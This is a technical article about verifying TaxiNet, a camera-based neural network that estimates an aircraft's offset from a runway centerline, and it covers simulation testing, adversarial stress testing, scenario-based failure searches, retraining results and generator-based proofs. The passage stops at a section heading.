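# TaxiNet: verifying a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera

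## The taxiing system and why it is hard to verify

TaxiNet is a neural network that Boeing built so that an aircraft could follow the painted centerline of a runway or taxiway by camera, without a pilot steering. It takes an image from a camera on the wing and estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centerline in metres, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centerline in degrees. A separate controller, which uses no machine learning, converts these estimates into a steering command. Boeing shared the system with outside researchers, and from about 2020 it became a common test case for methods meant to prove or disprove that an aircraft steered from images stays where it should.

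Boeing developed TaxiNet for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020), a joint paper from Boeing and two University of California campuses, describes it as an experimental system and a "simple prototype not intended for deployment". The programme was a response to a mismatch between neural networks and aviation rules. According to Collins Aerospace, an avionics company that led some of the programme's research on Boeing's taxiing platform, civil certification assumes that engineers can completely specify and verify a component's behaviour before anyone operates it. But a neural network gets its behaviour from training, and nothing in its code traces back to a design requirement, as Cofer (2020) points out in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for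 Learning-Enabled Systems*.

Taxiing is one of the easiest cases of this problem in aviation, because the aircraft moves slowly on flat ground along a painted line and can stop. Using a camera also had a practical motive. Boeing's patent *Aircraft positioning on a taxiway* gives satellite positioning as the main way for an autonomous aircraft to locate itself on the ground, but notes that even the best receivers have limited accuracy and can lose their signal to weather or interference. A camera that tracks the centerline could correct the satellite position or replace it.

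It is hard to establish whether TaxiNet has ever steered a real aircraft. Fremont and colleagues ran it in X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator, as did He, Yu and colleagues in *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, a NASA and Boeing paper that calls the system ACT (Autonomous Center Line Tracking). Boeing (2025) reported that its "auto taxi" technology had steered a single-engine Cessna Caravan at a NASA facility in California, with pilots on board and largely hands off the controls. In *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, Warwick describes the technology as based on machine learning and the tests as part of a project with the European aviation regulator. But Boeing's report does not mention TaxiNet or describe a neural network. The TaxiNet simulations use the same type of aircraft, but there is no public basis for applying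 their results to the system Boeing tested.

### Once round the loop

The camera is mounted on the right wing and faces forward. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a simulated Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxiing at 5 m/s along runway 04 of Grant County International Airport in Washington State. The camera provides one image per second, so the aircraft travels 5 m between images.

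The Boeing network, a large model that the company gave to researchers, takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers. Most of the proofs use a much smaller model, the small network, which Julian and colleagues designed so that verification software could handle it. Their preprocessing crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, resizes the picture to 128 by 256 pixels and converts it to grayscale. It then divides the picture into 128 square boxes and replaces each with the average of its 16 brightest pixels, which leaves an image of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers. Using the brightest pixels presumably helps keep white paint visible in the smaller image. Finally, the preprocessing shifts all the values so that their mean is 0.5, which helps the network handle changes in lighting.

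The perception network, which turns an image into estimates, processes each image on its own. He and colleagues stress that their version learns no time series, only a mapping from one picture to one pair of estimates. Without memory, the network cannot detect that its estimate has jumped by three metres in a second, which no taxiing aircraft could do. Boeing's patent describes a more cautious design that uses earlier estimates to correct each new one.

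Next comes the steering law. The one that recurs in the proofs, and that *SAVER* (2024), a paper on a sampling-based verification toolbox, also uses, is

$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta$$

where *p* is the estimated cross-track error, *θ* the estimated heading error and *φ* the angle of the steered front wheel. This is proportional control: the further off the line the aircraft seems to be, or the more it seems to point away from it, the harder it steers back.

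The aircraft then moves, and the usual model of its motion has two lines:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p + v\,\Delta t\,\sin\theta$$

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t\,\tan\phi$$

Here *p* and *θ* are the true values, *v* is the speed of 5 m/s, *L* is the 5 m between the front and main wheels, and Δ*t* is a short time step. The first line gives the aircraft's sideways movement, which grows with the angle between its heading and the centerline. The second gives its change in heading, which is proportional to the tangent of the wheel angle. The model leaves out wind, tyre slip and any delay in the steering. The new position determines the next image, and the cycle, called a closed loop, starts again.

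If the network makes no mistakes, the system steers the aircraft steadily back toward the centerline. Suppose the aircraft starts 5 m off the line, pointing straight down the runway. The command is −0.74 × 5 = −3.7 degrees. Held for one second, it turns the aircraft about 3.7 degrees toward the line and moves it about 0.16 m inward. (The 0.16 m comes from tracking the turn continuously. A single one-second step would give no sideways movement, because the sine of the starting angle is zero.) The second image shows the aircraft 4.84 m out and already pointing inward, so the command shrinks to about −1.9 degrees. The aircraft is 2.8 m out after five seconds and 0.9 m out after ten, by which time it has rolled 50 m. It never points inward by more than about 6.5 degrees.

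The steering law mixes metres with angles, and papers often print it without saying whether the angles are in degrees or radians. The code released by Katz, Corso and Strong in *CS236G_VerifyGAN*, a Stanford course project on the small network, labels its data in metres and degrees and analyses a region of 11 m and 30 degrees either side of zero. Its documentation does not give the unit of the steering angle, but it must be degrees. At the worst corner of that region the law gives a command of 21, which is a plausible angle for a front wheel in degrees but more than three full turns in radians. The second motion equation gives a change in radians, so anyone who adds it to a heading in degrees without converting gets an aircraft that turns 57 times too slowly.

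### Several systems under one name

"TaxiNet" covers several networks, and a result about one of them says little about the others.

| Version | Input | Network | Controller | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing network | Colour, 360 × 200 | 24 layers; mean errors of 1.185 m and 7.86 degrees on 11,108 images | Simplified controller with a few discrete states | Păsăreanu and colleagues |
| Larger Boeing variant | Colour, 360 × 200 | About 100 layers, over two million parameters | Proportional-integral-derivative | Asaadi and colleagues |
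| Small network, original set-up | Grayscale, 8 × 16 | 3 hidden layers, 32 units | Rudder command 0.015*p* + 0.008*θ* | Julian and colleagues |
| Small network, later set-up | Grayscale, 8 × 16 | As above | Steering angle −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ* | *SAVER*, and most of the proofs |

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) reports the figures for the Boeing network, measured on images that Boeing supplied and considered representative. The network's heading estimates are poor. With the steering law above, which was not the controller in that study, an error of 7.86 degrees would shift the command by about 3.5 degrees, as much as if the aircraft were 4.7 m further from the centerline. Păsăreanu and colleagues also sorted the network's continuous estimates into a few numbered classes, only three of them for heading error, so their probabilities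 apply to a coarser system than the one Boeing built.

Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) present the larger variant in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*. They describe the vehicle as an unmanned aircraft and tested it in a commercial flight simulator. Its controller responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, so the worked example above does not apply to it.

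The small network's two controllers strike nearly the same balance between returning to the line and straightening up, although their coefficients look different. One produces a rudder command and the other a wheel angle, and they use opposite sign conventions. In the first, a metre of offset has the same effect on the command as 1.9 degrees of heading error, and in the second the equivalent is 1.7 degrees.

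Networks with the same architecture can differ in what they learned. Fremont and colleagues received a version from Boeing without knowing which images it had been trained on, and later trained their own. Cofer's team at Collins deliberately used badly trained networks, for example one trained only on morning images, to test whether a safety monitor would catch the mistakes.

### Why good answers on single images are not enough

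The simplest way to test such a system is to run it many times. Julian and colleagues ran 400 simulations of the small network, 100 under each of four cloud conditions, from random starting positions within 5 m of the centerline and at random times between 9 am and 3 pm. After 20 seconds the aircraft was 0.287 m from the line on average and 1.015 m at worst. This is a good result, but it doesn't guarantee much. Even if all 400 runs count as successes, they are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.75 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. That limit also applies only to conditions like those in the sample. Julian and colleagues list skid marks, puddles and paint spots among the things that a real taxiway has and a clean simulation may not.

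Falsification makes better use of the same simulator than sampling conditions at random and counting failures. A program searches for a run that violates a stated requirement, using the outcome of each run to decide what to try next. Any violation it finds shows that the simulated system fails under those conditions, but a search that finds none does not prove that the system meets the requirement, because the program may not have tried the conditions that cause a failure.

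A proof covers every case within its assumptions, including those that nobody simulated. Software that produces such proofs for neural networks has existed for some years, and for image networks it usually addresses a property called local robustness. Take a recorded image *x* and a network *f* with a single output. The property holds if

$$\|\tilde{x}\|_\infty < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; |f(x+\tilde{x}) - f(x)| < \epsilon$$

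In words, changing each pixel by less than *δ* changes the output by less than *ε*. The software either confirms this for every disturbance *x̃* of that size, which sampling cannot do, or returns one that breaks the property.

These proofs don't establish that the aircraft is safe, however many there are, partly because robustness compares the network's estimates only with each other. A network that outputs "zero metres, zero degrees" for every image passes the test but never steers. A proof could instead require the estimate to stay within *ε* of the truth, but it would still cover only the neighbourhoods of images that somebody had recorded and labelled.

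Even if every image had a known error bound, the system would still be hard to verify, because an error's effect on the aircraft depends on the errors before and after it. Suppose the aircraft follows the steering law and motion equations above and is rolling exactly along the centerline. If the network misjudges its position by 5 m in a single image, the aircraft turns the wrong way for one second, recovers with the next images, and strays a little under 0.6 m before it returns. If the network instead misjudges the heading by just one degree, but in the same direction every time, the aircraft settles and stays about 0.6 m (0.44/0.74) from the centerline, where the two terms of the steering law cancel. A test of single images would rate the 5 m error as far worse than the one-degree bias, although both move the aircraft about the same distance off the centerline.

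Average errors like the 1.185 m in the table therefore do not answer the main question. The feedback loop smooths out much of the error when it varies randomly from one image to the next, but errors with a persistent cause, such as a shadow across the runway, push the aircraft the same way until the cause is gone. Because the steering depends on the estimates, a run of errors can also take the aircraft to positions and angles that were rare in the training data, where the network may be even less accurate.

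### What a proof about the whole loop must cover

The property that matters concerns the aircraft's path, and Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give it a precise form. Let *x* be the state of the aircraft, which here means its cross-track and heading error, and let *e* stand for everything else that affects the picture. One turn of the loop is then

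$$x_{k+1} = D(x_k,\; C(P(x_k, e_k)))$$

where *P* is the camera, which produces an image from the state and the surroundings, *C* is the perception network together with its steering law, and *D* is the motion. The reachable set after *k* steps contains every state that the aircraft can get into from any permitted starting state, under any permitted sequence of surroundings. The system is safe for a given number of steps if no reachable set up to that point overlaps the unsafe region, for instance the grass beside the pavement.

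Computers can rarely calculate such a set exactly, so they compute an over-approximation, a larger set that contains every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones. If the larger set includes no states on the grass, the aircraft will stay off the grass, but if it does include some, they may be states the aircraft can't reach.

The excess comes from ignoring how the steering command depends on the aircraft's position. If the aircraft starts anywhere between 4 and 5 m off the line, pointing straight, again with perfect perception, the command lies between −2.96 and −3.7 degrees, depending on the starting position. After a second the possible states form a thin line, from 3.87 m out with a heading of −2.96 degrees to 4.84 m out with a heading of −3.7. A program that records only the ranges of positions and commands must allow for every combination of the two, which gives a rectangle.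 One corner represents an aircraft that started at 5 m but received the command for 4 m, which cannot happen. The next step starts from the whole rectangle, so the excess tends to grow. In an illustration by Cai and colleagues, an earlier method marks nine cells of a grid as reachable after two steps, although the true set would fill fewer than three.

Better algorithms can shrink that excess, but they do not help with *P*. Computing a reachable set requires specifying which images the camera might produce when the aircraft is, for instance, 2 m left of the centerline and pointing 5 degrees to the right. Those images depend on sun, cloud, rain, worn paint, tyre marks, and dirt on the lens. Nobody has a formula that includes every image that could arise and excludes the rest. Cai and colleagues conclude that reasoning over the images possible in the real world "is not a precise mathematical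 statement", so a proof about them cannot begin. A faster computer, or a network with three units in place of 32, would not remove this obstacle.

No steering law could be proved safe if the proof had to allow every possible image. The small network's input has 128 pixels, each with 256 possible shades of grey, which gives about 10^308 different images. Nearly all of them look like static, and some will make the network report almost anything, whatever the aircraft's true position. This pessimistic assumption is still useful, and *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) starts from perception that can be arbitrarily wrong and works out what the rest of the system needs from it. Allowing only small disturbances of recorded images gives a set that is easy to define but far too small, because the afternoon shadow of a wing, for example, changes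 many pixels by a lot.

A compromise is to use geometry to calculate where a painted line falls in a camera's view. Cai and colleagues judge such camera models accurate but unsuited to complicated scenes. A formula for the line's position does not account for puddles, for example.

Most of the work on TaxiNet therefore replaces the camera with something that can be analyzed mathematically. Some researchers train an image generator, a second neural network that produces runway pictures from the aircraft's state, and prove properties of the loop with the generator in the camera's place. Păsăreanu and colleagues remove the images and use a table of how often the Boeing network produced each output in each state. The table depends on which images were used to build it, so *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides Boeing's images into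 bright and dark ones and builds a separate model of the network's mistakes for each. Other researchers set a bound on the estimation errors and prove that the aircraft is safe as long as the errors stay within it, but whether they do has to be shown separately.

Each replacement makes a proof possible, but the proof applies only to the replacement. Cai and colleagues say of their own method that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

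## Failures found by searching in a flight simulator

A search for failures only requires running the system, and a flight simulator can draw the camera's view for any position, time of day and weather that it supports. The search does not need a mathematical description of every image the camera might produce. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls this a black-box approach because the search uses only the system's inputs and outputs. The approach therefore also works on networks too large for proof software.

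The two main searches for TaxiNet failures differed greatly in what they could change. Julian and colleagues changed the brightness of individual pixels. Fremont and colleagues changed the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position, and used the simulator to generate the resulting images.

### Small changes to the pixels

Julian and colleagues tested the small network with its original rudder controller, using a method called adaptive stress testing. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Usually the program learns to control a vehicle well. In adaptive stress testing it controls the vehicle's surroundings instead, and it earns the most reward by making the vehicle fail in a likely way. Failure here meant a cross-track error of more than 10 m. The search looks for a series of image disturbances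 *a*₀, *a*₁ and so on, one per image, that solves

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}} \; \prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \Pr(a_i) \quad \text{subject to a failure at step } t$$

where Pr(*a*) is the assumed likelihood of a disturbance. After each image the program receives the logarithm of that likelihood as its reward, so adding up rewards amounts to multiplying likelihoods. A run that ends without a failure brings a very large penalty, which increases with the aircraft's distance from failing. The program therefore learns to cause a failure first, and only then to cause a likely one.

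The search is difficult mainly because images have many pixels. Even the small network takes 128 as input, and the number of possible disturbances grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so trial and error would seldom find a harmful one. Julian and colleagues let the search choose only the size of each disturbance and whether it should push the steering command up or down. A network verifier called Marabou then computed the pixel values.

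Marabou checks whether the rudder command can change by at least *ε* when no pixel changes by more than *δ*. It either returns a disturbance that causes such a change or proves that none exists. To find the largest possible *ε*, Julian and colleagues ran ten of these checks at once, with evenly spaced values of *ε*. They then subdivided the gap between the largest value that Marabou could achieve and the smallest that it ruled out, and repeated this until the gap was no wider than 0.003. The controller gives a rudder command of 0.003 for an offset of 0.2 m, so the disturbance they found is very close to the most harmful one of its size. Because the steering law is linear, they could also merge it into the network's last layer and have Marabou analyse the whole path from image to rudder command as one network.

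The researchers mainly chose the sequence with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible sequences, image by image. The algorithm mostly follows the branches that have earned the most reward, sometimes tries a new one, and evaluates each new branch by simulating a random continuation. Trying every sequence would take far too long, because even two options per image give about 67 million sequences of 26 images.

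The table shows some of the results. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.028 is about 7 of the 255 steps between black and white.

| Largest change per pixel | Options per image | Images until failure | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 2 | No failure found | – |
| 0.027 | 2 | No failure found | – |
| 0.028 | 2 | 26 | −125.8 |
| 0.035 | 2 | 21 | −147.9 |
| 0.040 | 2 | 11 | −98.1 |
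| 0.035 | 6 | 46 | −249.5 |

At 0.020 the aircraft never strayed more than 5 m from the centerline. At 0.040 the search could drive it off the left side of the taxiway by pushing the command the same way in every image. At 0.035 a constant push was too weak, but the search found that it could first turn the aircraft to the right and then swing it sharply left and off the taxiway. With six options per image, the search made the aircraft swing back and forth across the centerline, further each time. Testing single images would not reveal either failure.

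The runs also pointed to a weakness in the network: the disturbances had much more effect when the aircraft crossed the runway's dashed centerline in a gap between two dashes. Julian and colleagues checked this by replaying the learned strategy from different starting points along the taxiway, and the aircraft reached the edge only when it crossed in a gap. They also worked backward from the disturbed 8 by 16 images to full-size pictures that could have produced them. In those pictures, the lines along the taxiway's edges were too dark to make out easily, though many full-size pictures shrink to the same small one, so the reconstruction is only one possibility. The network apparently depends on the edge lines, most of all when there is no paint directly in front of the aircraft. They suggested that a second camera on the left wing might help. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based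 Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) used simulator images to compute where a TaxiNet aircraft would fail, and likewise traced some failures to the one-sided camera and others to positions near the runway's edges.

### How likely is the "most likely" failure?

To calculate the likelihoods in the table, Julian and colleagues treated each image as independent of the last and gave each disturbance a probability that depends only on its largest pixel change, following a bell curve centred on zero. The published values fit a standard deviation of 0.01. A disturbance of 0.028 is then 2.8 standard deviations from zero, and the failure requires one that large in 26 images in a row. Under these assumptions, the sequence is about 10^44 times less likely than the same stretch of taxiing with clean images.

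That number is a poor guide to real taxiways, because the assumption makes some disturbances seem too rare and others too likely. Lasting disturbances are more common than it implies, since a single cause, such as a dirty lens, can affect every image. It also gives every pattern with the same largest pixel change the same likelihood, so a pattern that Marabou computed to do the most damage is treated as no rarer than random speckle. The likelihoods are useful for ranking the sequences that the search found, but not for estimating how often an aircraft would leave the taxiway.

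The search did not always find the most likely failure. The six options at 0.035 include the two stronger ones, so the six-option search could have found the 21-image failure, but it returned a 46-image failure with a much lower likelihood. Julian and colleagues explain that the extra options are mostly weak disturbances, which seldom lead to failure and make a good sequence harder to find. They also tried deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to predict the reward from any state. It found a more likely failure, at −166.7, than tree search did with six options, but a less likely one than tree search found with two. Deep Q-learning took 24 to 36 hours, compared with one to six for tree search, but it produced a strategy that works from any starting position.

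Random disturbances did much less harm than the ones Marabou computed. Julian and colleagues tried 5,000 random disturbances per image, which took about as long as running Marabou, and used whichever changed the command most. At a size of 0.035, the chosen disturbances never moved the aircraft more than 5 m from the centerline.

A rough calculation suggests why. If a network gave all 128 pixels equal weight, the most harmful disturbance would shift every pixel by the full amount, each in the direction that pushed the output the same way. In a random disturbance, the effects of the shifts mostly cancel, and even the most harmful of 5,000 uniform random disturbances would have only about a fifth of the maximum effect. The real network does not weight its pixels equally, but the effects of random shifts mostly cancel there too.

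### Random noise and a stricter limit

Random noise can still make the steering noticeably worse. *SAVER* (2024) tested the small network with the later steering law by adding independent random noise to every pixel of the reduced image. The noise had a variance of 50, or a standard deviation of about 7 if brightness runs from 0 to 255. The simulated aircraft started 5 m off the centerline at an angle of 10 degrees and taxied 100 m. To meet the requirement, it had to end within 1 m of the line with at least 90 percent probability.

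The toolbox works out beforehand how many runs it needs. If the measured distribution of outcomes is to lie within *ε* of the true one everywhere, with confidence 1 − *β*, the number of runs *N* must satisfy

$$N \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\beta}$$

With *ε* = 0.1 and *β* = 0.001, this gives 381 runs, which took about two hours in the simulator. The system failed the test. The limit had to grow from 1 m to 1.9 m to include 90 percent of the measured outcomes. A second method, which widens the limit until it includes every run in its sample, gave a limit of 2.25 m.

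An *ε* of 0.1 allows an error of ten percentage points in these figures, so the true probability of ending within 1.9 m could be as low as 80 percent. The noise still clearly matters. With perfect estimates, the same steering law would bring the aircraft to within 0.1 m of the line over that distance, and in the clean simulations of Julian and colleagues, which used the earlier controller, the small network ended at most 1.015 m from the line.

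If the brightness scale is 0 to 255, *SAVER*'s noise was also about as large as the disturbances at which the adaptive search began to find failures. Random noise of that size left the aircraft a metre or two off the line, while noise computed to mislead the network took it more than 10 m off. The random result is more relevant to sensor noise, and the computed one to deliberate interference. Neither test covers a change in the light or a real object on the runway.

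### Weather, light and position

Fremont and colleagues from Berkeley, Santa Cruz and Boeing searched for failures of that more ordinary kind. They studied the version of TaxiNet supplied by Boeing, with a hand-written steering controller, rather than the small network. They used VerifAI, a toolkit that generates test scenarios, runs them in a simulator and records how well the system did in each.

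Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 m of the centerline. To test a wider range of situations, the team also let it start up to 8 m away, where it would break that rule immediately. For those runs, they used a weaker requirement that the aircraft get within 1.5 m of the line in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the run ended at 30 seconds.

VerifAI converts a requirement like this into a number called its robustness, written *ρ*. (This has nothing to do with the local robustness of a network to pixel changes.) A positive score means that the run met the requirement, a negative one that it did not, and the size of the score gives the margin. For the weaker requirement the general definition reduces to

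$$\rho = 1.5 - \max_{10 \le t \le 30} |p(t)|$$

where *p*(*t*) is the cross-track error in metres after *t* seconds. The first 10 seconds drop out because the aircraft may use all of them to reach the line. If it never strays more than 1.2 m after that, it scores 0.3, and if it reaches 4 m it scores −2.5. A search needs such a score because a plain pass or fail does not show which of two successful runs came closer to failing, and so gives no hint about what to try next.

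The search covered six parameters:

- the aircraft's sideways position, up to 8 m either side of the centerline
- its position along the runway, from 0 to 2,000 m
- its heading, up to 30 degrees either side of straight ahead
- the time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm
- the type of cloud, from six options between clear and stormy
- the amount of rain

The team described these in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes, in which a short program can specify how likely each value is and which values go together. For example, it rains in a third of the runs, and only under cloud types that can produce rain. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up that used TaxiNet to build run-time monitors, includes the whole 16-line program. Fremont and colleagues chose the ranges so that an aircraft that steered well could always reach the centerline in 10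 seconds.

Searching over such parameters gives every failure a description that an engineer can understand, such as "8 am, overcast, 300 m down the runway". Fremont and colleagues stress that their failures could easily arise in reality, unlike a pattern of altered pixels. The search also has to choose only six numbers instead of 128 or 216,000, but it can find only failures that some combination of those six will produce.

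Random sampling was enough to find failures. In over 4,000 randomly drawn scenarios, the aircraft met the weaker requirement in only 55.2 percent and left the runway in 9.1 percent. These figures come from a second round of experiments, on a copy of the network that the Berkeley team trained themselves. They had run the first round on Boeing's own copy. After Boeing told them how it was trained, they trained theirs and repeated the experiments to make sure that small differences between the two groups' computers did not affect the results. The behaviour was qualitatively the same in both rounds.

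### Three causes

To find out why the aircraft failed so often, the team plotted the robustness score against each parameter. Time of day had a strong effect. Almost every run in the late morning succeeded, but early in the morning the aircraft consistently failed to follow the line, which the team attributed to dim light.

Position along the runway made little difference to the score except between about 1,350 and 1,500 m, where the typical score fell to around −30. By the formula above, a score that low means the aircraft was more than 31 m from the centerline. The airport map showed a second runway crossing the first at about 1,450 m, and in the simulated images the crossing hid the centerline and the edge markings.

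The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 am the system did much worse under dark stratus cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did much worse under the clear sky. Brightness could not be the reason, since the network did very well at noon, when the light was strongest. The team compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. The shadow was much fainter under cloud.

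To test this explanation, they fixed the aircraft's starting position, kept the sky clear and changed only the time of day. Then they repeated the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator. The score rose and fell sharply through the afternoon with shadows on, but these swings disappeared with shadows off. This is much stronger evidence than the plots because only the shadows differed between the two sets of runs. It would be very hard to get at a real airport, where nobody can remove an aircraft's shadow without changing the sunlight.

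He and colleagues found the same pattern with a different tool and a much looser limit of 40 feet (about 12 m). Their system's success rate was high from about 9 am to 1 pm and lower earlier in the day, but it fell sharply after 1 pm, when the wing cast a shadow on the runway. Its designers had trained the network on images from 9 am. This suggests that the network failed because its training images contained no such shadow, so it never learned to ignore one.

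Unlike random sampling, their search method fits a quick statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next run, favoring conditions near the border between safe and unsafe. Needing fewer runs matters because a run can be slow. In a later paper on the same system, *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann (2024) report that each trip down the runway takes about three minutes because the simulator works in real time. At that rate, 4,000 runs would take more than eight days.

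He and his colleagues also simulated faults in the camera. When they set its brightness or contrast badly wrong, the aircraft usually veered left onto the grass. They imitated dirt on the lens with a black square 10 pixels wide. The square had little effect in most parts of the image, but it made the tracking drastically worse when it covered a few areas near the horizon and the front wheel. A test with dirt in one randomly chosen place would probably have missed this.

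### The network or the controller?

To find out which part of the system was at fault, Fremont and colleagues reran the failures they had found, using the aircraft's true cross-track and heading errors in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the requirement every time. They concluded that the network's mistakes, rather than the controller, had caused all of the failures.

The result shows that the controller works when it receives correct estimates, at least in the situations they repeated. But in operation the estimates will always contain some error, and how much that error matters depends partly on the controller. He and Schumann compared two networks with different flaws, one slightly biased on one side of the centerline and the other very inaccurate at large distances on the other side. Both kept the aircraft on track satisfactorily in full runs, which He and Schumann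 credit to the controller. In the Berkeley study, a steering law that reacted less strongly to a single bad estimate might also have prevented some of the failures with the same network. The team did not try this, and it would probably not have been enough at the crossing, where the markings disappear for several images in a row.

### What retraining fixed

After attributing the failures to the network, Fremont and colleagues trained new networks from scratch. For training data, they drew new scenarios from the same Scenic program and took one image from each. They used the same number of images and the same training settings as for the original network, so any improvement had to come from the choice of images.

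| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenarios | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread scenarios | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Training on random scenarios alone removed most of the failures. The new network performed about equally well all day and under every type of cloud, which fits the idea that the original had seen too narrow a range of light. For the next network, the team chose scenarios with a Halton sequence, which leaves fewer gaps and clusters than random choice. This network met the requirement about as often as the previous one but left the runway much less often, about 24 times in 4,000 runs compared with 156. That difference is too large to be explained by chance in the test scenarios. But the team reports only one network of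 each kind, and two networks trained on equally good images can also turn out differently, which weakens the evidence that even spacing caused the improvement.

Neither network could handle the crossing. For the last network in the table, the team changed the program to take half the training images, instead of a fifth, from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 m. They also increased the share from the first 400 m, where the retrained networks had trouble too. The aircraft then rarely left the runway at the crossing, although it still typically strayed by several metres. Everywhere else, this network did worse than the other two retrained networks. The total number of images was fixed, so the share from the stretch between 400 and 1,200 m fell from 40 percent to 10.

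VerifAI could also find by itself the difficult stretches that the team had picked out from the plots. The team used cross-entropy sampling, which tries a batch of scenarios, shifts the probabilities toward those that went worst, and repeats. After about 1,200 runs on the network trained with random scenarios, the sampler placed 95 percent of the starting positions between 1,200 and 1,600 m and most of the rest in the first 200 m.

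Adding the failures found by the search to the training data didn't help. The team continued training the 82 percent network with 20 percent more images, chosen in one of three ways. More images from the general program raised its success rate to 85 percent. Images from the failures that cross-entropy sampling had found left it at 82 percent, and images of the crossing alone lowered it to 73 percent.

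Fremont and colleagues do not explain the drop. One possibility is that images of the crossing contain too little information. If the markings are hidden, a network can't learn to determine the aircraft's position from them, and training it to give the right answer anyway may teach it to rely on details that mean something else on the rest of the runway. But this can't fully explain the drop, because the network with the best result had also trained on many extra images of the crossing. The differences were that it trained on them from the beginning and that they came from a longer stretch of runway. A system that has been retrained on its known failures needs a complete new test, because improving its performance in one place can worsen it in another.

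The best network still failed in 14 percent of runs, which the team calls "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system". Even that figure probably makes the network look better than it is, because the test scenarios came from the same program and the same runway as the training images. An airport with different markings and crossings would be a harder test.

### What a search can settle

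Corso and colleagues note that a single bad run refutes any claim that some bad event never happens. The claim that the aircraft stays within 1.5 m of a line is of this kind. Anybody with the simulator and the six parameter values can repeat the run and see the aircraft leave the runway. The search uses no over-approximation, so a failure it finds cannot be a false alarm about the simulated system. A search can also support a causal explanation when researchers can turn off the suspected cause in the simulator, as they could with the shadows.

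A search that finds no failure proves much less than one that does. Julian and colleagues found none at a pixel change of 0.027, but that does not make this level safe. Marabou's result for each image is a proof, but the search that connected the images tried only some of the possible sequences and started near the centerline. A longer search, or one that started 5 m from the centerline, might have found a failure at a smaller disturbance. This is a practical concern, because the six-option search missed a better failure that it could have found.

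More runs help, but six parameters allow a great many combinations. Testing ten evenly spaced values of each of the five continuous parameters with each of the six types of cloud would take 600,000 runs of 30 seconds, or nearly seven months on one simulator. The starting positions along the runway would still be 222 m apart, and the 150 m stretch where the aircraft did worst would lie between two of them, at 1,333 and 1,556 m. Random sampling found that stretch easily because starting there was enough to cause trouble in most kinds of weather and at most hours. But if all values were equally likely, 4,000 random runs would have less than a one percent chance of including a failure that needed one particular tenth of every continuous range and one particular type of cloud.

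A search that learns from earlier runs can find rare failures sooner, but it tends to keep finding the same kind. The cross-entropy search on TaxiNet, for example, ended up putting nearly all its runs at the crossing and the start of the runway, and was then no longer likely to discover anything new in between. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) criticizes searches that look for the single best failure, since a system may fail in several unrelated ways. It instead trains a diffusion model, the type of generative model best known for producing pictures, to generate many different failures. On five test problems, this found a greater variety of failures than the methods it was compared with.

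The percentages also depend on how the team chose the scenarios, so the 9.1 percent of runs that left the runway is not an accident rate. The Scenic program makes 6:30 am as likely as noon, and it often starts the aircraft several metres off the line at an angle that a taxiing pilot would rarely allow. The figure would fall if most runs began near the centerline, and rise if more of them began just before the crossing. Comparing two networks on the same scenarios avoids much of this problem, so the improvement from 55 to 86 percent is more informative than either number alone.

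A search can't find failures caused by conditions that its parameters leave out. Fremont and colleagues originally included a tyre mark on the runway, but removed it after finding that its effect on the original network was negligible. This was a reasonable simplification, but the retrained networks were never tested with the mark. The scenarios also contain no snow, worn paint or other aircraft. All of the runs took place in X-Plane, whose shadows, rain and crossings may affect a network differently from real ones. Julian and colleagues proposed using a real aircraft on a taxiway to check the simulator's accuracy, but left this to future work.

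## Proving safety with generated runway images

Nobody can describe the real camera's images mathematically, but an image generator can take the camera's place in a proof. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, joined such a generator to the small network and added the later steering law. They proved that, in the resulting loop, the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting states and settles near the centerline. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2022) published a journal version under the same title, which later teams have used as the baseline for their own methods.

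Julian and Kochenderfer had already applied this proof technique to neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance, which take in a handful of numbers about the two aircraft. Katz (2023), in the thesis defence *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis*, says this was possible because the network had few inputs and the set of plausible inputs was well defined. A network that takes camera images meets neither condition. An image generator solves both problems, because it has few inputs and the proof counts every image it can produce as plausible.

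### Training the image generator

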